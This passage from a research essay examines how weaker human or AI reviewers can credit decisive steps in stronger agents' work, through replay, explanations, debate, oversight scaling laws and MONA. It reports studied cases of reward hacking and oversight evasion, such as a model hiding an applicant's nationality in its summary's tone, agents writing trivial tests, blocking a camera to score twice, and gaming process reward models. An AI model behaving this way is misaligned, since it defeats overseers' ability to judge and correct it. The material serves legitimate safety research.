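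Reviewers may also have less to read in future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best model it had tested before, the figure was about 6 minutes.

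### Few labels on success

Nearly all of these labels concern failures. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses three of the main collections, including one with 2,226 runs, and every run in them failed. The annotators marked bad steps and almost no good ones. But an agent that outplays its reviewer will mostly succeed, and the reviewer will want to know which steps to credit.

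CodeTracer includes successful runs, but its annotators marked only the steps in them that contributed nothing. These were redundant, such as reading the same file twice, or trial and error, such as a change that the agent later reversed. By the system's own analysis, about 22% of the steps in successful runs were ineffective. At that rate, a successful run of 40 steps would have about 31 useful steps, and the labels don't show which of those were decisive.

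Even these marks could be wrong with a stronger agent. AlphaZero's bishop detour ended in a retreat, but it made a later queen sacrifice possible. An annotator who followed the CodeTracer rule and didn't see the detour's purpose would have labeled it trial and error.

Success is harder to trace than failure because the annotator has no obvious place to start. When a test fails, the annotator can look for the cause of the error message. A passing test depends on every necessary step, including trivial ones such as opening the right folder. To find the decisive steps, the annotator has to estimate how much each one raised the chance of success, which requires knowing about alternatives that the record doesn't show.

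Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, uses deliberately inserted errors instead of asking people to find existing ones. *ReCast* (2026) describes the method as taking successful runs, inserting an error at one step, and keeping the cases in which the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs whose cause is known without human judgment. It also shows that the original step was necessary in some sense, because a worse one ruined the run.

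Inserting an error at a labeled step and checking whether the task then fails measures something closer to the evaluation gap than to uplift. An obvious recapture in chess would pass the same test, since missing it can lose the game even though most players would find it. Unless an ordinary agent would plausibly make the inserted error, the label only identifies a step where failure was possible, which is probably true of most steps in a long task.

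### When decisive steps are rare

Suppose a run has 50 steps and one of them is decisive. A reviewer has a 60% chance of flagging it and wrongly flags 5% of the other 49. That sounds like a fairly good reviewer. On average, the reviewer makes 0.6 correct flags and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 wrong ones per run, so the share of flags that are right is

0.6 / (0.6 + 2.45) = 0.6 / 3.05 ≈ 20%

Four out of five flags are wrong because there are so many more ordinary steps than decisive ones. This is the same base-rate problem that makes most positive results false when doctors screen for a rare disease. In general, for n steps with one decisive step, a catch rate c and a false-flag rate f,

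share of flags that are right = c / (c + (n − 1) × f)

| Steps in the run | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| 50 | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| 120 | 60% | 5% | 9% |
| 50 | 60% | 1% | 55% |
| 50 | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 50 | 30% | 10% | 6% |

Raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% helps much less than cutting false flags from 5% to 1%. Longer runs worsen the results, and agents' runs are getting longer. The last row is a guess at how a reviewer might do when the skill gap is large, missing more decisive steps that don't stand out and flagging more harmless ones because they look strange.

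These rates are assumptions. Measuring them for people would require an independent way of knowing which steps were decisive, and most of these datasets use the human labels as the standard. The result also assumes that only one step was decisive. If five of the 50 steps were decisive, the same reviewer would make 3 correct flags and 2.25 wrong ones, so 57% of the flags would be right. This probably helps explain why about three quarters of the flags in Counsel were in the right place, since the models there were looking for errors of any kind, which are much more common than decisive steps.

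Telling the reviewer to choose only one step, as in Who&When, limits the number of wrong flags, but a reviewer who flags about three steps per run and then picks one of them at random will be right in only about 22% of runs. To do better, the reviewer has to judge which of the suspicious steps mattered most, and a large skill gap makes that judgment unreliable.

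## Helping a weaker reviewer find the steps that matter

A reviewer who can't choose among several suspicious steps can get help. Software can rerun the task to test a step, a program can explain in words what the step achieved, and AI systems that are better at the task can argue about it in front of the reviewer. With this help, the reviewer no longer has to match the agent's skill, but still needs a way to tell when the help is wrong.

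### Replaying the task

The most direct test of a step is to try the task again without it. Restore the situation just before the step, let the agent continue to the end n times, and count the successes. Then do the same from the situation just after the step. The estimated effect is

effect = (successes from after the step / n) − (successes from before the step / n)

If the true success rates are p₁ after the step and p₀ before it, the standard error of this estimate is

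√( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n )

Suppose a step really raised the chance of success from 50% to 60%. With eight replays from each point, the standard error is 0.25, so chance differences swamp the effect. With 100 replays it is 0.07, which is still too large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

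n = 2.8² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

The situation after one step is also the situation before the next, so a run of 50 steps has about 50 starting points.

| True change in success rate | Replays from each point | Replays for a 50-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 78,000 |
| 50% to 60% | 384 | 19,200 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 | 4,500 |
| 50% to 90% | 17 | 850 |

Very decisive steps therefore take fairly few replays to find, and slightly decisive ones take many. A 5% threshold would also flag about 2.5 of 49 ordinary steps by chance, as the imaginary reviewer in the previous section did. Software, unlike a human reviewer, can reduce these false flags by lowering the threshold to 0.1% and running more replays. This cuts the expected number of false flags to about 0.05 per run. Detecting a 10-point change then takes about 840 replays from each point, only a little more than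 twice as many as at 5%.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies this method to the written reasoning of language models, with 100 replays for each sentence. Sentences that organized the work influenced the answer more than those that carried out calculations. The decision to look for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture was also a step that organized the work.

### What a replay measures

The agent itself plays on in both sets of replays, so the effect is a form of uplift in which the agent is both the ordinary player and the continuation policy. If the agent takes a brilliant step every time, the replays from before the step will include it too, and its effect will be zero. To find the steps an ordinary professional would have missed, researchers would need a model of what that professional would do. Chess has Maia for this, but most agent work has no equivalent.

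The replay results also depend on how well the agent can finish the task. *SCAN* (2025) notes that replaying a mathematical solution from some step measures the model's chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is correct. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes how a correct step looks wrong if the model can't complete the solution, and a wrong step looks right if the model later notices the error and fixes it.

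These mistakes do measurable harm. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares error-finding models trained on three kinds of step labels. The model trained on human labels did best despite having the least data, and the one trained on replay labels did worst despite having the most. This favors human reviewers for mathematics that people can check, but it doesn't show that they would also beat replay on steps they can't follow.

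A replay can also make an essential idea look unimportant, because the agent may have the idea again later. If researchers remove an idea at step 10, the agent may come up with it again at step 12 and still succeed. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often regenerate key ideas. Its remedy is to look only at replays in which the idea never returns.

### Which step to blame

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, resamples one step of a failed run and compares the replays with the original failure. Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, including the step that caused the failure, so an irrelevant first step can look as important as the real cause. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still makes a detectable difference, the "point of commitment".

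Comparing replays from before and after each step also solves this problem, because an irrelevant step doesn't change the results. But the two rules can disagree. In the previous section's date-format example, the largest drop is at step 14, while the point of commitment is step 20, where a fresh decision would still save one run in five. Tracing backward leads to step 6 instead. More replays can't settle which is right, because the rules define the decisive step differently.

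Some failures also take two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. In a run where both did, redrawing either step lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.30. Each step appears to account for 0.70 of the failure, or 1.40 together, although redrawing both lowers the rate by only 0.91. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this double counting. It averages a step's contribution over every combination of the other steps that one could hold fixed or redraw. For step A this gives

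½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

and the same for B. In a test of this kind, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. That is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the tests used small artificial cases in which Shah had planted the cause.

### Replay on real tasks, and where it stops working

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used replay to train a model on real software problems. They chose up to four steps per run, favoring steps where the model was uncertain and steps that changed files. For each step, they restored the computer's state, made the model take a different action, and let it finish. The step's score was the original result minus the replay's result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

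A single replay gives almost no information about a single run, but the noise averages out over 24,000 training runs. With the same time on the same hardware, the model trained this way solved 41.7% of a standard set of software problems, against 36.7% for a model trained on final results alone. So the replays contained useful information about which steps mattered. But the method never tested steps the model took confidently, which could include some of its best and worst.

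Replay is impossible when nobody can restore the situation. Sending an email or issuing a refund changes things outside the agent's own computer, and Shah excludes tools with such effects. Li, Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that behaved consistently when rerun.

It also requires a reliable test of success that takes little effort to run. A software task may come with tests that a computer can run 384 times. If the task is to write a research report, someone has to grade every replay, and grading is what the reviewer needed help with.

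Replaying steps takes a lot of computation, even with automatic grading. *Beyond the First Error* used about 23,040 GPU-hours to run eight replays for each of nearly a million mathematical steps. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reduces the computation by using a trained predictor to estimate the effect wherever full replay would take too much. The method's gains took many updates to appear and depended on the computing budget.

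### Showing only the high-stakes moments

Software can pick out a few moments where the choice seems to matter and leave the judgment to the reviewer, instead of testing every step. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested this with 133 people who watched videos of agents playing Pacman. Each video showed five moments with some of the play around them. For about half of the participants, the software chose moments with a large gap between the agent's estimates for its best and second-best actions, and skipped near-duplicates. The others saw randomly chosen moments.

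The participants described each agent's strategy and picked which of two agents would score higher. Those who saw the high-stakes moments did better at both tasks. Some participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the screen the agent relied on, but in most cases this didn't significantly improve their answers.

This is encouraging, but the tasks asked about an agent's general habits, not which moment decided a particular game. The method also selects moments by their evaluation gap, so in chess it would include many obvious recaptures.

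The more serious problem is that the stakes come from the agent's own estimates. An earlier version of the method compared the best action with the worst. Huber and colleagues dropped that comparison because their agents had rarely tried some of the nine possible actions and had no sensible estimates for them. The gap between the best two actions is more robust, but an agent that overlooks a danger will still estimate a small gap there, so the summary will leave out the moment the reviewer most needs to see.

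### Explaining a move in words

Once a reviewer knows where to look, an explanation might help them judge the step. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as saying that people can still disagree with an engine but have lost the ability to explain why.

Language models write fluent chess comments, but many of the comments are wrong. To reduce these errors, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, located familiar concepts, such as king safety, in Leela's neural network and measured which of them changed most when a player made a move. They then had the language model GPT-4o write a comment about those concepts. Five players with online ratings above 1500 judged comments on 50 moves, using scales from 0 to 1, without being told which method had produced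 each comment.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a chess forum | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o with an engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o with an evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The concepts made the comments about as accurate as those of forum users, and considerably clearer. This is a little worrying, because the comments became more persuasive than human ones but no more reliable.

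The kinds of error that remained are also worrying, because the method mostly removed errors that a weak player could catch by looking at the board. Compared with plain GPT-4o, the share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or nonexistent pieces fell from 46% to 20%, and the share that misread an immediate tactic fell from 46% to 26%. But the share that misjudged long-term advantages stayed at 28%, and the share that wrongly evaluated the move or position rose from 32% to 34%. The judges agreed moderately well on correctness (κ = 0.54) but poorly on completeness (κ = 0.24).

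### Contrasting a move with its alternative

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, ask more specifically what becomes true after the best move but not after a weaker one. Their method, BinProp, has two stages.

1. A language model writes short programs that each test a position for one property. BinProp keeps a property if it is more common in 100,000 positions where the player to move is winning than in 100,000 where that player is losing. Being ahead in material, for example, holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones.
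2. To explain a move, Stockfish plays out several continuations after it and after the alternative. BinProp picks properties that are generally useful and that also separate the two sets of positions, and a language model turns them into sentences.

The properties are tested on 24 new positions. Eight follow from the good move, eight from the alternative, and eight from the good move followed by a later mistake that loses the advantage. The last group exposes accidental differences between the moves. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may distinguish the two moves perfectly without explaining the advantage, since the pawn is still there after the advantage is gone. The score is the lowest accuracy across the three groups.

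When Press and Golubev asked the language model Fable 5 for distinguishing properties, it scored 3.1%. With BinProp it scored 29.6%, the best result of eight models. Kim and colleagues' concept-guided method, which they also ran with Fable 5, scored 5.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to written commentary, which had to be translated into code and scored zero if the translation failed. But it suggests that comments people rate highly can contain little that applies to the next position.

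Even 29.6% is hard to call a success, because tossing a coin for each position would average about 35% on this score. The comparison is imperfect, since an irrelevant property usually gives the same answer on every similar board and so scores zero. Still, the chosen properties typically failed on at least one of the three groups. When the researchers used the test answers to pick the best property from all eight models, the score rose to 66%. Part of that increase is luck, but it also suggests that the models had often proposed a good property that BinProp didn't select.

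Human players favored BinProp's explanations less clearly than the engine did. Fifteen titled players compared explanations and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split). When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If titled players agree this little about which explanation is better, a weaker reviewer's sense of having understood an explanation is poor evidence that it is good.

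### Do explanations improve play?

Testing what people can do with an explanation is better than asking which explanation they like. Cui and colleagues gave 30 students puzzles from a chess book, some with no help, some with the book's explanation, and some with a plan that a language model wrote from Stockfish's analysis. Scores are the winning chances after the student's last move, and perfect play would have scored 0.722.

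| Help | Opponent plays the expected replies | Opponent also tries other replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Book's explanation | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Language model's plan | 0.604 | 0.513 |

Both texts helped. Against the expected replies, the model's plan closed about 56% of the distance to perfect play, and the book's explanation closed 45%. When the opponent could choose the most awkward of three replies, these figures fell to 27% and 33%. The differences between the two texts are small relative to the spread of the scores, so the reversal in their ranking may be due to chance. The drop is more interesting, because a reader who has learned only the main line hasn't fully understood why the move was good.

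Concepts alone made very little difference. On a separate set of 100 Lichess puzzles, where perfect play would have scored 0.877, the language model o3 scored 0.622 without help and 0.611 with a list of the relevant themes. With Stockfish's best replies given in full, it scored 0.851. An explanation that a step "improved king safety" may therefore be true but give a reviewer no way to check it.

### Convincing reasons and true ones

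Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Stockfish chooses a move by evaluating millions of positions per second, so there may be no short reason for its choice.

The kind of explanation a reviewer needs depends on their purpose. To decide whether a step was good, the reviewer needs only a true and checkable statement about its consequences, even if nothing like it occurred in the agent's computation. To predict what the agent will do next time, or to find out whether it had an aim it didn't disclose, the reviewer needs the actual cause of the step. An explanation can pass every test described so far without giving that cause, and it would then be useless for these two purposes.

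A commentary program built on the assumption that every move has a purpose could mislead reviewers. When a programming fault made Deep Blue play a random rook move, such a program would probably have supplied a purpose for it, and Kasparov's team, who were looking for one, might well have found it convincing.

### A critic for the judge

If an AI system's account of its own work is misleading, a second system might point out the flaws. In debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight, AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. The same model, in a separate role as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge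 saw only the proposer's side.

The score averages the judge's F1 for correct and for incorrect answers.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Share each solves alone | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
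| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

A wide skill gap didn't prevent the critic from helping, since the two pairs with the widest gaps gained the most or nearly the most. The gains varied with whether the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong answers, and whether the judge checked what the critic said. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16 to 31% with one. It relied on the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs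 are too few to establish a rule.

Argument beyond the opening statements had no measurable benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who also saw rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. One independent criticism, checked once, helped about as much as a full debate.

This is good evidence that a weaker judge can benefit from a stronger critic's help, but it comes from models judging whole answers rather than people judging steps. When a program is wrong, the critic can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can run the program to check. There is no obvious equivalent check when the agent has succeeded and the reviewer wants to know which step deserves the credit.

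### Oversight across a measured gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight weakens as the skill gap grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to judge, catch or contain an opponent, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. They fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by users' votes on a public comparison site.

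From those lines they calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 general rating points. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of two checks that each succeed 70% of the time succeeds only 49% of the time.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
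|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side arguing for the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge is hardly better than chance. Debate looks far better than the other games because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the others.

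These are extrapolations from fitted lines, and nobody ran the chains. The games also differ in what makes them hard. The game of planting a flaw in a program is closest to the reviewer's problem, because the overseer has to notice one bad passage among ordinary ones. Stronger models succeeded more often in that game mainly because more of their planted flaws worked, and their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The 10% figure is therefore a weak guide to how quickly a reviewer loses the ability to find a bad step.

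### Taking advice from liars

Two amateur games of a variant called Deception Chess tested people instead of models. A weak player, advised by three stronger players, faced an engine. Two of the advisers secretly wanted the player to lose. The organizer meant this to resemble people asking AI systems for help with AI safety without knowing whether the systems are honest.

In the first game, the player was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers around 1500 to 1600. The player won, but afterward put a 70% probability on one of the liars being honest. That liar had correctly argued against an aggressive queen move that the honest adviser recommended. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler ending, and the others found this suspicious. The liars had also given mostly good advice early on to gain trust, which helped the player win.

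The second player was new to chess, and the advisers had online ratings of about 1900. With time running short, one dishonest adviser urged the player to capture a rook with a knight. The honest adviser recognized this as the decisive step and called it a horrible blunder before it was played, but the player captured the rook anyway, lost the queen and then lost the game.

The second player also had trouble with chess notation and didn't know there were two liars. Two games with different players can't show that the wider skill gap caused the loss. But the gap did change the discussion, because the advisers could rarely explain more than a move or two ahead and so relied on general principles, which a liar can cite as easily as an honest adviser can.

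*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes a larger, related experiment in which every member of the chess team was an AI agent. A single deceiver could erase the benefit of working as a group, and the agents tended to follow the majority. Warning them about possible imposters also had a drawback, because they took the warning as evidence that one was present. The experiment covered 14 conditions but only one language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

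### Who checks the tool

With all of these aids, the reviewer relies less on their own judgment and more on a tool. Replay depends on the test of success and on how the agent happens to finish. A summary of high-stakes moments depends on the agent's own estimates, a written explanation depends on the program that wrote it, and a debate depends on the critic.

Chess players have good reasons to accept this bargain with Stockfish. It has played enormous numbers of games with undisputed results, tablebases can check it exactly in small endings, and other strong engines can contradict its evaluations, as they did when Sadler looked for the turning point between Leela and Stockfish. No tool for reviewing open-ended agent work has a comparable record. A tool that critiques research plans might be excellent, but showing that would take years of finished research, and by then the tool would be obsolete.

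Developers can already test a tool on problems with known answers. Shah planted the causes of failures, and Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring in advance whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic. Both precautions are sensible, but they're limited to problems whose answers people know, so a tool can pass and still fail on the harder work the reviewer needs it for.

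Chess could provide a stricter test. Researchers could give club players an adviser that is much stronger than they are but occasionally wrong, ask them to mark the decisive moves in engine games, and score the marks with Stockfish. The most useful comparison would be between how often the players reject the adviser when it is wrong and how often they reject it when it is right.

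## What to reward when step labels are unreliable

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries steps, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high scores. Training uses mistaken scores the same way as correct ones, so if a reviewer misjudges a step, the agent learns the misjudgment.

Step B of the imaginary game shows how much damage this can do. The hard move keeps a winning chance of 0.60, the usual alternative leaves 0.20, and the agent currently finds the hard move 10% of the time. A reviewer gives a move 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. They approve the alternative 70% of the time because it looks normal, and the hard move only 40% of the time because they often miss its point. Suppose that each round of training multiplies a move's probability by e^(average mark) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After ten rounds, the odds of the hard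 move are

(0.10 / 0.90) × e^(10 × (0.40 − 0.70)) ≈ 0.0055

| What the training uses | Average for the hard move | Average for the alternative | Hard move after ten rounds | Agent's winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 10% | 0.24 |
| Reviewer's marks | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.6% | 0.20 |
| Reviewer's marks, without the unclear cases | 0.80 | 0.70 | 23% | 0.29 |
| Final results | 0.60 | 0.20 | 86% | 0.54 |

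The third row assumes that the reviewer approves the hard move in 40% of cases, rejects it in 10%, and can't judge it in the other 50%. Counting the unclear cases as 0 treats them as rejections. Scoring them 0.5 instead would give the hard move an average of 0.65, which is below the alternative, so training would still discourage it. The trainer therefore has to leave the unclear cases out. This only helps if reviewers know when they haven't understood a move, and Alekhine, for example, was sure about the rook move he wrongly blamed.

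Final results are noisy, since the hard move still loses 40% of games, but the noise averages out. By the formula for replays in the previous section, about 20 games with each move are enough to distinguish a win rate of 0.60 from one of 0.20. The reviewer's error is systematic, so collecting more marks from people with the same blind spot would only make the trainer more confident in the wrong answer.

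Misplaced credit can also teach an agent a combination of steps that is worse than either the old habit or the new idea. If a reviewer praised AlphaZero's queen sacrifice but marked the bishop detour that prepared for it as wasted, the reviewer would be training the agent to give up its queen in positions where this loses.

### Rewarding steps that people approve

Researchers call training on step-level feedback "process supervision." Step labels show where a failed solution went wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that they also reveal when an agent goes wrong midway but still reaches the right answer. Training on these labels also keeps the agent to methods that people endorse, which matters if its methods could do harm.

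In an early comparison using math problems for schoolchildren, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022) found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, but the reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step under the best method that trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% under the best process-based method.

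Those percentages are averages over two raters who often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and rise to 22.8% if one rater was enough. The corresponding range for the process-based method is 0.5% to 7.1%. The problems were elementary arithmetic, and the annotators who labeled steps for training could see a reference solution.

The best-known result in favor of process supervision comes from harder, competition-style problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labelers went through each solution until they reached the first mistake. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second model that learns to predict such labels and can supply them in bulk. When it chose among many solutions to each test problem, it picked a correct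 one 78.2% of the time. On recent science and math exams it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using identical sets, with the large reward model replacing the human labelers. Step labels again gave better results, which they attribute to easier credit assignment.

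This is solid evidence that step labels are useful when people can check the steps, but much weaker evidence about decisive steps. The labelers knew the correct final answers and were looking for mistakes. They also distinguished steps that made progress from steps that were merely correct, but the scoring method that worked best treated both as correct. It multiplied the estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with one brilliant idea and 19 routine steps could score the same as one with 20 routine steps.

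Lightman and colleagues also used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. When later researchers trained an agent with a reward model in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), its step scores kept rising while its success at the task peaked and then fell. They tried to detect this by training several reward models on different parts of the data, but all of the scores rose together.

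In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), models trained against a reward model that had learned from labeled steps began to exploit it by producing empty or nonsensical answers that it rated highly. When the researchers replaced the labels with machine-generated ones, the empty answers disappeared, but the models instead wrote each solution as one long step. An agent that decides where its steps begin and end can influence how anyone grades them.

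According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), outcome checks are cheaper and harder to exploit where a true answer exists, while step scores are better at locating errors but can encourage wordy steps with no content. However, a model may be able to learn to locate errors without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that learned from outcomes alone and scored 85.2 on a standard test of finding wrong steps in mathematics, higher than reward models many times its size. The researchers note that a correct answer in mathematics depends largely on correct intermediate steps. That link is weaker in most agent tasks.

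### Rewarding results

Outcome feedback doesn't require anyone to identify or understand individual steps. AlphaZero learned the bishop's detour from the results of its own games. If a human grandmaster had graded its moves, it would probably have learned not to play the detour. This is a very strong argument for outcome feedback if the aim is to exceed what people know how to do.

Outcome feedback works in chess because the designers want the agent to win by any legal moves. Elsewhere, an agent can get a good result by means that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking, and outcome feedback reinforces those means along with everything else the agent did. The hardest cases to catch involve several steps that each look acceptable. An agent might first change how people will evaluate its work, then do work that only passes the changed evaluation. A reviewer who can't explain why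 the agent succeeded may not be able to tell reward hacking from brilliant work.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents over many steps without rewarding plans that people don't understand. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximize

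reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgment in their place:

reward for this step + approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes it without seeing what happens next. An early step that secretly prepares a later trick gets no reward from the trick, so training gives the agent no incentive to learn it.

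The researchers compared the two methods in three small settings, giving both exactly the same rewards.

- A language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. With MONA it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.
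- A model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decision.
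- An agent on a small grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, where a camera ended the game after one box. Under ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in two. With MONA it pushed in one.

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. So avoiding the penalty wasn't the only reason it did this. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

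Another version of the loan experiment shows a problem with using the replay methods from the previous section to assign rewards. The researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision, instead of asking the overseer for a prediction, and used that decision as approval for the summary. The hidden signal came back because the frozen model also responded to the tone. Replay may be the best way to measure which steps affected a result, but a step score based on replay rewards any step that helps produce the result, including a trick.

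MONA can keep an agent from learning good moves that the overseer undervalues. Suppose the overseer at step B expects a winning chance of 0.15 after the hard move and 0.20 after the alternative. The agent will learn the alternative, however many games the hard move would have won. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, writing that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach because its value surprised the experts. MONA keeps the agent from learning harmful plans that the overseer can't recognize, but it doesn't help the overseer recognize decisive steps, so the agent misses some of those too.

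How much it gives up depends on the overseer's continuation policy. An overseer who approves only steps they could follow up themselves limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. One who predicts how useful a step will be to the agent can approve more, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the better choice in most cases. People can often recognize a good plan they wouldn't have thought of, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's ideas. The agent could also explain a step before the overseer judges it, although a persuasive explanation makes it easier for a bad step to win approval.

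MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose reward hacking they considered detectable and fixable. That judgment may need revisiting for the agents of late 2026.

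An overseer would also have to be available for millions of steps, which in practice means training a model to imitate one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this on the grid with the camera.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

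Agents trained with the learned overseer did not cheat, but they rarely completed the task and so had few opportunities to cheat. Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the failures mainly to too little training. It remains unclear whether a learned overseer can be good enough to teach the task without also letting agents cheat again.

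### Training on a few selected steps

Labels can also determine which steps an agent learns from, instead of how much reward each step gets. Three recent methods use a language model to select those steps.

*ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to select at most 30% of the steps in successful examples of agent work as critical, such as making a plan or correcting an error. The agent was trained to imitate only those steps, though it still saw the others. *CRISP* (Mo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents with a bonus for avoiding needless steps. To label the steps, a large model worked backward from the agent's final answer, checking whether each search had contributed evidence that later steps didn't already supply. A smaller model then learned to reproduce these labels. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used an expert model to find an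 agent's mistakes, explain each one and write a corrected action. The agent then learned to produce both the explanations and the corrections.

| Method | What the selector sees | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLaS | The whole expert trajectory | Training on every step | 65.9 against 60.5 on familiar tasks, 38.4 against 36.2 on new ones |
| CRISP | The whole run and its final answer | Rewarding correct answers only | 15% and 33% fewer turns on two benchmarks, about equal accuracy |
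| Critiques | The run, reference actions and grading criteria | Training on corrected actions only | 8.4 points higher success on average |

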